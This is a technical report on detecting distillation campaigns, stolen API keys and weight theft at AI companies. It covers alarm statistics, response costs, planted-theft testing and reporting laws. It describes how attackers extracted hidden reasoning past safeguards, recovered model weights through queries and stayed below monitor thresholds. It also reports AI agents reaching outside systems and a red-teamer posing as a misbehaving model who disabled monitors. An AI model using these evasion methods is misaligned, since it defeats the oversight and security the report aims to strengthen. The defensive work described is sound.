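If two prompts each contain 40 five-word sequences and share 30 of them, they have 50 distinct sequences in total, so their similarity is 30/50, or 60%. Prompts from unrelated customers can score highly when the customers use the same coding tool, since the tool adds its own instructions to every request. The company should keep a list of these common instructions and ignore them when comparing prompts.

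### Distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account. A coding agent that calls a model every 20 seconds makes 670 calls in under four hours, so a limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also have stopped many honest customers.

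Anthropic's September report gives enough detail to compare later campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280, if all went through these accounts |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

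A volume alarm might have caught the first two, but Moonshot's accounts looked like those of light users. This was partly because real people had written the requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was silently forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers.

Each account reveals little on its own, so most of the evidence is in what the accounts share. DeepSeek's accounts had common payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Prompt templates also linked accounts. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. That request is reasonable by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest abuse.

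A single link between accounts can be innocent. A company may pay for many accounts with one card, and students at a university may share a network address. Among 100,000 accounts there are about five billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a million would still link about 5,000 pairs. The defender should look for several independent links before treating accounts as a group.

A group of accounts may not belong to one attacker, even when good evidence links them. Commercial proxy services resell access to people who can't buy it directly, and one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

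#### Attempts to obtain the model's reasoning

Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic test in which a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

Attempts to extract this reasoning leave clearer traces than ordinary questions do. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each with a different trick. Claude's safeguards rejected most of them, and the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A long run of varied, refused requests is therefore an early warning, even if the model reveals nothing.

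Moonshot and DeepSeek used a different method. Claude returns a reference instead of its raw reasoning, and the customer's software sends that reference back with the next request. The two companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. A gateway can detect this by recording which session received each reference and flagging any reference that appears in a different session. This check might also flag a customer who restores a saved conversation.

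#### The American advisory and the dispute

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the international brand of Zhipu) extracted billions of tokens from American models. Anthropic's September report covers five of these six companies and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

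The agencies recommend watching for three things in particular:

- new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance
- subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest
- individual accounts with the throughput of a large company

They also describe software that automatically moves requests to another route when a provider blocks one. A sudden fall in one group's traffic and a matching rise in another's may therefore mean that the same campaign has switched routes.

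AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and both the advisory and Anthropic acknowledge that distillation is legitimate in itself. Fortune (2026) treated Anthropic's accusation as part of a dispute over what counts as standard industry practice. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, and asks how much performance the Chinese companies gain. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is a much stronger claim than saying they used it.

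Request logs can show that thousands of supposedly separate customers were acting together, in breach of the terms they had accepted, but not how much of a rival model's ability came from the copied answers. Outsiders can't easily check even the evidence of coordination, because the logs belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

#### What Anthropic's defences have achieved

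Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new measures have cut distillers' data harvest by 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting plenty of ordinary answers. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and its estimate can only include campaigns it knows about.

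According to 许, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. Its classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1% of harmless traffic. New accounts can no longer edit the conversation that led to a piece of reasoning, and accounts that keep trying to extract the reasoning get lower usage limits.

### Looking for coordinated questions

Early detectors examined one customer at a time. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was designed for image classifiers. For each new query, it measures the distance to the same customer's nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. For natural images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Artificial images made to probe the model tend to produce distances that bunch together, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances no longer fit the curve. If an attacker splits the queries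 among many accounts, each account has too few for the test to work well.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied what a company can still find if the attacker has removed every shared card, address and device. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It converts each question into numbers that represent its topic.
2. It compares each account's topics with all traffic from the previous four weeks.
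3. It looks for a group of accounts whose topics have shifted together.
4. It raises an alarm if the group stands out more than almost any group in past weeks.

Khilar mixed 50 simulated attack accounts into real chatbot traffic and tried two ways of picking out the group. One gives more weight to accounts that differ greatly from normal. The other considers only the direction in which each account differs from normal. After settling on the design, Khilar tested both on 17 later weeks of traffic.

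| Accounts added to the traffic | Weeks flagged, by size of shift | Weeks flagged, by direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers asking questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% |
| The same, with half the questions replaced by ordinary ones | 0% | 57% |
| Attackers using real users' questions, with extra maths | 0% | 4% |
| Ten honest accounts testing a model on maths | 87% | 100% |
| Three honest accounts doing the same | 88% | 34% |
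| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% |

In logs from earlier weeks, tests that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. Examining groups of accounts clearly helps, but the monitor flags honest researchers as readily as attackers because it detects when a group becomes interested in the same subject and cannot determine the reason.

No amount of tuning would completely solve this problem. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the company accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. The chance of detecting the campaign in a given week is then at most

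α / π

If such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the company accepts false alarms in 1%, it can catch the campaign at most 20% of the time.

Evasion made the answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on 3,000 answers from each campaign. The easily detected maths questions raised its score on a maths test by 10.4 points, while campaigns that evaded every detector raised it by at most 4.4. A larger student model might give different results, and an attacker that forwards real customers' requests, as Moonshot did, has plenty of natural questions.

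The attacker can also build up slowly, so that the campaign becomes part of the monitor's baseline for normal traffic. This reduced detection by direction from 98% of weeks to 32%, and detection by size from 80% to 2%. Comparing the current baseline with an old copy would make gradual changes easier to see.

The experiment was easier than real monitoring because attackers made up 14–50% of the accounts, while 50 attacker accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a low false-alarm rate with useful detection. The method is more promising for finding the rest of a group when some of its accounts are already known. Starting with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96–100% of the total, although the test used the campaign's true size and thresholds chosen with knowledge of the results.

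### Linking accounts by timing

A company can also link accounts without reading any prompts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only the times when each request arrived and when its response ended.

Campaign software usually runs a fixed number of workers. Each one sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends the next, while a piece of code called the dispatcher chooses the key. If eight such workers take turns with 40 keys, at most eight requests are ever in progress, and the total stays fairly steady. The total for 40 independent customers would rise and fall much more. The difference shows up in this ratio:

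R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ)

Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on key i, N is the total across all keys, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. Independent customers give an R of about 1. If eight workers are each busy 80% of the time and pick from 40 keys at random, R is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2.

The request pattern can also show how many workers the operation uses. If a group of accounts sends two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds to finish one request and start the next, the operation must have eight workers.

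Timing worked well for finding the rest of a campaign's accounts once another alarm had identified a fifth of them. Khilar measured how often timing ranked a remaining campaign account above an unrelated one. For several common dispatchers, including random choice, it did so 92–100% of the time after 20 minutes of traffic. The figure was 72% when the campaign used keys in strict rotation, and the ranking was no better than chance when agents took a new key for each task.

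Rotation leaves another trace because activity moves through the list of keys in order. A separate test for this pattern found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, in a public record of commercial AI traffic. Random delays of up to 30 seconds did not hide a rotating dispatcher.

An attacker can avoid detection by giving each worker its own key. The accounts then look exactly like honest customers running long jobs, so no timing test can tell the two apart. The method also can't distinguish a campaign from a company that spreads its work over several keys. In Khilar's tests, an imitation company with ten keys was among the easiest groups to link.

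*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) offers a different defence, which works without identifying which accounts belong together. It links the random choices behind answers to similar questions from different accounts. Each account still gets answers with the model's normal variety, but someone who pools answers from hundreds of accounts gets less independent data. A company that also uses replay would have to log these linked choices so that the verification server could reproduce them.

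### Extracting weights and training data through queries

Some attackers want information about the model itself. The entry *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attacks and defences, lists three aims: copying the model, finding out whether a particular text was in its training data, and reconstructing some of that data.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that queries could recover the final layer of commercial models. This layer turns the model's internal values into a score for each token:

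scores = W × h

W is the layer's table of weights and h is a list of d internal values. A model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but only 1,024 internal values, so its lists of scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects more than 1,024 complete lists can find d, then work out W up to an unknown mixing of its columns. For two small OpenAI models, the queries cost less than $20.

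The service returned only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. But it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so the researchers could bring different tokens to the top and read their probabilities. At four new scores per request, one complete list of 50,000 scores takes 12,500 requests, and 1,024 lists take nearly 13 million.

This attack should be easy to see in a log that records request options, because the attacker repeats short prompts, asks for a single token and probabilities each time, and keeps changing which tokens to favour. But if the attack were spread over 24,000 accounts, each would make only about 530 requests, so the company would again have to combine requests across accounts to see the pattern. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers reported the attack. The recovered layer is a small part of a model, and the method doesn't extend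 to the rest.

Someone looking for training data might submit the openings of known documents to see whether the model completes them, or request token probabilities for long passages. A publisher checking whether the model was trained on its books, or a researcher studying privacy, would send similar requests. The company could check whether the account tests a few related works or thousands of unrelated ones, but even a broad search could be legitimate research.

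### Stolen and resold keys

A stolen key belongs to a real customer with a history, so the defender can compare today's use with the same key's use last month. This makes a single account much more informative than in a distillation campaign.

A thief usually doesn't know what a stolen key can do, so they test it first. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, documented this in 2024 in attacks it called LLMjacking. The thieves sent requests with an impossible limit on the length of the response. The error message showed whether the account could use the model, so the thieves didn't have to generate any text. Thieves might also request the list of available models or send a one-word prompt to each.

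The attacker then uses the endpoint heavily or resells access to it. Sysdig estimated that a victim's bill could reach $46,000 a day in the worst case, or about $32 a minute. At that rate, an alarm that checks spending once a day might not go off until the victim has been charged the full $46,000, while one that checks every five minutes could go off after about $160.

| Stage | What the log may show | Innocent cause |
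|---|---|---|
| Testing | Requests for many models, several refusals, very short prompts | A developer comparing models, or an automatic health check |
| First use | A new network, country or client program | A move to another cloud provider |
| Heavy use or resale | A jump in spending, new languages, activity at all hours | A product launch |

The sequence is stronger evidence of abuse than any one stage. A key is probably stolen if it has been used to call one model from one server for six months, then is used to try 12 models from a new country and its spending doubles within an hour. The company can lower the key's spending limit and ask the owner about the requests. If the customer has just launched a product, this would do less damage than cutting them off.

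Some thieves are harder to notice. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a key normally carries all of a software company's traffic, a few hacking sessions may barely change the total. In that case, the network address and the subject of the requests are better signals than the bill.

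Thieves can also collect keys on a large scale. One member of the same criminal network downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November 2026 that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency also named "illegal API resellers" as one reason attacks with AI agents have become cheap.

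The proxy services that Anthropic describes resell access through both stolen keys and fraudulent accounts, so a request from a distillation campaign may arrive on an honest company's key. Banning that company would punish the victim, so the provider should instead replace the key and keep the old key's records, which may help identify the reseller's other accounts.

### What monitoring costs honest customers

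Heavy use alone is weak evidence of abuse. A business processing a million documents may use one template, several keys and all the tokens it has paid for. The company running the endpoint can ask such customers to register large jobs and link their accounts openly, which leaves fewer unexplained groups of accounts to investigate.

Researchers who test models are harder to accommodate because they send standard questions in bulk, and those who study security may deliberately send forbidden requests. Approved research accounts would prevent many false alarms, but attackers want those accounts too. Anthropic found that distillers most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and now checks applicants to all three more strictly.

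Mistakes are more serious when the customer can't see them. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan for a related measure, which would make its model Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing models. Anthropic would not tell the users, and the measure would affect an estimated 0.03% of traffic. A researcher selected by mistake might publish poor results and never know why. The agencies also report that distillers test the quality of the answers they collect, so an attacker may be more likely than an honest customer to notice the change.

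Visible measures also have drawbacks. According to 许, Anthropic has charged since September 2026 for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so customers pay even when a block is a mistake. Some developers have had to rewrite their software for the new restrictions on reasoning. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

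When a customer's contract forbids keeping prompts, the company could still keep the times, token counts and network addresses, which are enough for timing analysis and spending alarms. The gateway could also calculate a template fingerprint and a safety score as the request passes through, then discard the text. The contract would have to allow this, and investigators would have no prompt to read after an alarm. Anthropic lists abuse of these no-retention arrangements among the methods that state-linked researchers use to evade its controls. Anthropic argues that access to its most capable biology features will have to depend on at least basic record-keeping.

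When customers buy access through a cloud platform or reseller, the developer may see one large account with thousands of people behind it. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some resellers automatically disguise information about their users. The developer could require resellers to send a stable pseudonym for each end customer, so that it can follow one person's requests without learning who they are. The reseller would also have to check payment details for links between those pseudonyms, because the developer can't. Without such an arrangement, the developer can block individual requests, but banning the account would also cut off all the reseller's honest customers.

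## Setting alarm thresholds, responding and testing the monitoring

Banning an honest customer by mistake cuts off their access, and a false alarm in a training cluster can leave thousands of accelerators idle. A company therefore has to decide how much suspicion justifies each response, which depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

### One attack among 100,000 responses

Suppose a company checks 100,000 responses a day, and one of them is part of an attack. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, while one with a rate of 0.01% raises about 10. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts takes about 167 hours of work a day at the higher rate and less than two at the lower rate.

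A stricter threshold usually misses more attacks. The table uses made-up detection rates to show the trade-off. It assumes staff can read 50 alerts a day, which they pick at random.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| False alerts per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance that the detector flags the attack | 95% | 60% |
| Chance that a given alert is the attack | 0.1% | 6% |
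| Chance that staff read the alert about the attack | 5% | 60% |

The strict detector misses 40% of attacks, but staff are still more than ten times as likely to find the attack with it, because they can read its whole queue. The chance that an alert is real comes from this formula:

P(attack | alert) = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of responses that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and f is the false-positive rate. Most companies should expect far fewer than one attack a day. At one attack a year, about one in 6,000 of the strict detector's alerts would be real.

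Requiring two signals before raising an alert can shorten the queue while missing fewer attacks than the strict detector does. Suppose replay verification flags 1% of honest responses, and a separate monitor flags 1% because of unusual activity on the server that produced them. If the two signals are independent, only 0.01% of honest responses will be flagged by both, or 10 a day. If each signal catches 90% of attacks, requiring both catches 81%, compared with 60% for the strict detector. Alerting on either signal would catch 99% of attacks but raise 1,990 false alerts a day.

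The two signals may share an innocent cause, such as a software update that slightly changes a server's responses and also starts an unfamiliar program. If a tenth of the honest responses that replay flags also trigger the other monitor, staff get 100 false alerts instead of 10. The company should measure this overlap on normal traffic before relying on the multiplication.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million old transcripts. The transcripts flagged by the first pass contained the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. A queue like this is workable when a model reads it and nobody needs the answer that day, but an alarm meant to stop a theft in progress has to be much more selective.

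### Choosing a threshold from the time available

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which proposed replay verification, divides thefts by speed. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the paper's definitions.

| Speed of theft | Time available | Who or what should respond | Suitable alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Too short for a person to intervene | An automatic block | A hard limit that normal traffic shouldn't reach |
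| Intermediate | Days or weeks | A security team on call | A threshold that gives the team no more alerts than it can read |
| Slow | Months or years | Periodic review | Totals over weeks and months |

In one example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes less than a second over a 1-gigabit connection. No single server sends much, so the automatic block has to act on the site's combined traffic or on the destination.

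Stealing a model slowly may not be worthwhile, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. This reasoning applies only to large files, not to encryption keys.

Egress caps and replay verification give staff more time, but the company's whole response still has to fit into it:

time to detect + time to review + time to act < size of the weights / speed of the theft

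*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which an OpenAI agent used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A thief limited to 100 gigabytes a day would have taken about 12 gigabytes by then, or a fifth of the compressed copy of the 1-terabyte model in the earlier example. Without a cap, the thief could have finished long before anyone looked. Most of the delay came after the review began, so a faster detector would have saved little time.

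For alarms that people review, the company can base the false-positive rate on how many alerts its staff can handle. If they can read 50 alerts a day and the company checks 100,000 responses a day, the rate can be at most 0.05%. If five detectors share the same staff, each can have a rate of 0.01%. Rinberg and colleagues recommend using harmless traffic to set a threshold that meets this kind of target rate. Setting it accurately takes a lot of traffic, because a 0.01% threshold would flag only about ten of 100,000 harmless responses. A rule that checks the same evidence every day has repeated chances to raise a false alarm, which the sequential test described earlier takes into account.

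### What each response costs

The costs below are for an example cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each costing $2.50 an hour. The assignments in the last column are suggestions.

| Response | Cost | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle outgoing data | Customers wait longer | An automatic rule or the engineer on call |
| Isolate a machine | $20 an hour for eight accelerators, or much more if a training job stalls | An automatic rule for inference servers, the engineer on call for training machines |
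| Replace keys | Customers' software stops until they install the new keys | The security team on call |
| Suspend an account | One customer loses service, or thousands if it belongs to a reseller | The abuse team, with senior approval for resellers |
| Pause a training run | $25,000 for each idle hour, plus any lost work | The head of security or a deputy on call |
| Cut the site's outside link | Every customer served from the site loses access, and so may remote staff | The head of security or a deputy, or an automatic rule if two independent counters show a breach of the cap |

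Isolating one training machine can stop all the others, because they wait for its results. If replacing it takes 10 minutes and the job then repeats the 15 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint, the interruption costs about $10,400.

Pausing the run for every alert can cost more than the losses it prevents. Suppose the company faces one attack a year, which would cost it $100 million, and uses the strict detector above. Pausing for an hour after each of the 3,650 false alerts a year would cost about $91 million. The detector catches 60% of attacks, so the pauses would prevent an average loss of $60 million a year. If a ten-minute review could clear 99% of the false alerts without dismissing the real one, the pauses would cost less than $1 million a year. The review only works if the theft takes much longer than ten minutes, which is another reason to have a cap.

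Some pauses last longer. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand. Leaving the example cluster idle for three weeks would cost $12.6 million, though a company could use the machines for other work.

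The response also has to suit the attack. Pausing a training run doesn't protect checkpoints already in storage, and cutting the outside connection doesn't stop sabotage already running inside. If an intruder holds several keys, the company should replace them all at the same time, because replacing one could warn the intruder to use the others. Staff isolating a machine should normally disconnect it from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence that a shutdown would erase.

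Someone has to be able to make these decisions at night and on weekends. A written rule could have required OpenAI to pause its test after the June alert, no matter who was running it. The person who orders a pause shouldn't need permission from the team whose work will stop, and that team shouldn't be able to restart the run alone.

### Testing with planted thefts and faults

When a monitor raises no alarms, nothing may be wrong, or the monitor may have stopped receiving data. A company can find out by staging a theft. Testers create a file of random data as large as the model, store it beside the real weights and send it to an outside server that the company owns. Random data reveals nothing if the test goes wrong. The testers should try the transfer at full speed, spread over a day, and in small pieces over a month. A few people need to know the schedule so they can call off a false emergency,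 but the staff on call shouldn't know about the test.

For each test, the company should record when the transfer began, when the first alert fired, when a person opened the alert and when the transfer stopped. It also has to count the transfers that staff never noticed. If staff notice four transfers after 4, 6, 9 and 40 minutes and never notice a fifth, the average of about 15 minutes leaves out the fifth, which is the most important result.

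A few successes don't prove much. If the monitoring catches all of n planted transfers, the lowest detection rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

0.05^(1/n)

Detecting all 20 planted thefts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 86%. Showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 detections without a miss, and showing at least 99% takes 299. These figures apply only to thefts like the planted ones.

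Simulated intruders test whether someone can defeat the monitoring. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That conclusion applies less to human intruders, who can plan the attack where the company can't see.

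Deliberate faults test how staff interpret alerts. Testers can stop one log, slow one accelerator or disconnect a sensor, then see who notices and how long it takes. A harder test combines a fault with a staged data transfer from the same machine. If the engineers replace the machine and close the case without finding the transfer, the company has learned that a hardware problem can hide a theft.

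### Counting what the monitors read

A detector can't flag traffic that never reaches it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse, which the company hadn't noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a sense of how much traffic can go unfiltered.

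Comparing the number of requests the gateway handled with the number the classifier checked each day could expose such a gap within a day. If the gateway counts 100 million and the classifier 97 million, someone should look for the other three million. The company should compare the counts separately for each route, because 97% coverage overall could still leave one group of users with no monitoring. It can also send a harmless test prompt through every route each day and check that it triggers the classifier.

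Searches of old records also need to be checked for omissions. Anthropic's first review of its test runs relied on an AI agent to search for transcripts in which a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of them, including the January incident. Staff later found the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Comparing the search results with a complete list of test runs might have revealed the omission sooner.

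### What an outside reviewer can establish

In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

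Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of the safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It takes tests on the live systems, not a document review, to measure how many attacks the monitors would catch or how quickly staff would respond. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

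Anthropic has since started to give a METR team more access, similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

More access doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

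Publishing an alarm threshold in a review of the monitoring would help a thief stay below it. The company could still let the reviewer publish the number and type of planted attacks, the share detected and the response times.

### Risks that monitoring creates

The logs are themselves worth stealing, since many of the responses they hold are private. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day and keeps it for a year accumulates 365 terabytes. The company can delete the text after a few weeks but keep accounts, times, sizes and destinations for longer, and suspend deletion when an investigation begins. It may need to keep transcripts of its own agents longer than customers' conversations. Analysts should see an alert's score and basic details first. They should have to give a reason before opening the text, and the system should record who opened it.

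Monitoring software often has administrator rights on every machine, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. It can also cause damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. A company should install updates on a few machines first and give sensors read-only access wherever possible. The server that collects the logs shouldn't be able to run commands on the machines it monitors.

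An employee who knows the alarm thresholds can stay just below them. If an alarm fires at 5 gigabytes of unexplained traffic a day, a thief who sends 4.9 gigabytes a day can take the 62.5-gigabyte compressed model in 13 days. The company could pick a new secret threshold at random between 2 and 5 gigabytes each day. Sending 4.9 gigabytes would then escape the alarm on only about 3% of days, and a thief who wanted to be sure of avoiding it would need more than a month. But the lower thresholds would also cause more false alarms. The company should log every change to a threshold and alert someone other than the person who made it.

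Using AI to sort alerts gives attackers another target. Rein argues that companies should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. For example, a transcript could contain a false statement that staff have already resolved the alert. The reviewing model should therefore be able to rank alerts but not close serious ones or run commands. Testers can plant similar text in the logs to see whether it misleads the model. Staff should also review a random sample of the alerts that the model dismissed. If 1% of the dismissals are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

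If a model loses reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, training may favour behaviour that the monitor can't detect. Anthropic says it modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade detection.

Anthropic has also used a model to review part of its August report. The Next Web reports that the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and found the draft largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism. A check like this is quick enough to repeat often, but it isn't independent, because Anthropic built the model and chose what it could read.

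### When the law requires a report

Reporting deadlines are short, but the theft of model weights doesn't always trigger them.

| Law | Deadline | Does theft of weights count? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
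| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Yes for companies that follow the code of practice, which allows five days for a first report |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday gives staff good reason to believe a reportable incident has occurred, but they confirm it only at 10 a.m. on Monday, they have eight hours left to report it. The company should therefore record when staff learned each fact.

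Older summaries of the New York law can be misleading because its definition of a reportable incident changed after the governor first signed it. National Law Review describes the earlier version, which made theft of weights reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the final wording, which covers unauthorised access or theft only when it "results in death or bodily injury". JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives California's deadlines but uses the older New York definition.

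The New York report is brief. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, it contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. Even when a theft isn't reportable, the law requires developers' safety frameworks to address how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

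The EU duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the theft of weights. If a thief also takes users' prompts, data-protection laws may set separate deadlines.

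### Official guidance

American agencies have published several documents that a company can use to decide what to record:

- *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from NSA, CISA, FBI and agencies in four other countries, recommends logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and automating alerts.
- *AI Data Security* (2025), from several of the same agencies, covers records of where data came from and digital signatures that reveal later changes.
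- *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection* (2024), led by Australia's cyber agency with CISA, NSA and FBI among its partners, covers log collection and protection for computer systems in general.
- NIST's SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025) covers incident response, and its SP 800-53 catalogue includes controls for audit records and system monitoring.

The NIST draft on AI data centres and the September 2026 advisory on distillation, both discussed earlier, deal more directly with AI companies. All of this guidance largely leaves companies to choose their own alarm thresholds.

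### A checklist for judging the work

Models, staff and traffic keep changing, so a company should be able to produce current answers to these questions:

- Which sensor covers each route by which the weights could leave, and could an intruder on the machine holding them alter its records?
- How quickly could a thief take the compressed weights under today's cap, and how long did staff take to stop the last planted transfer?
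- How many alerts did each detector raise last week, and how many did nobody read?
- What share of yesterday's traffic did each monitor check on each route?
- How many planted attacks did the company run this quarter, and which ones did it miss?
- Who can pause a training run tonight, and when did that person last practise doing it?
- Can investigators trace an outgoing connection from last January to the job, account or agent that opened it?
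- Who can read prompts, change a threshold or silence an alarm, and who reviews the record of those actions?
- Which reporting deadlines apply, and who sends the first report?
- What did the last outside reviewer test directly, and what evidence did the company withhold?
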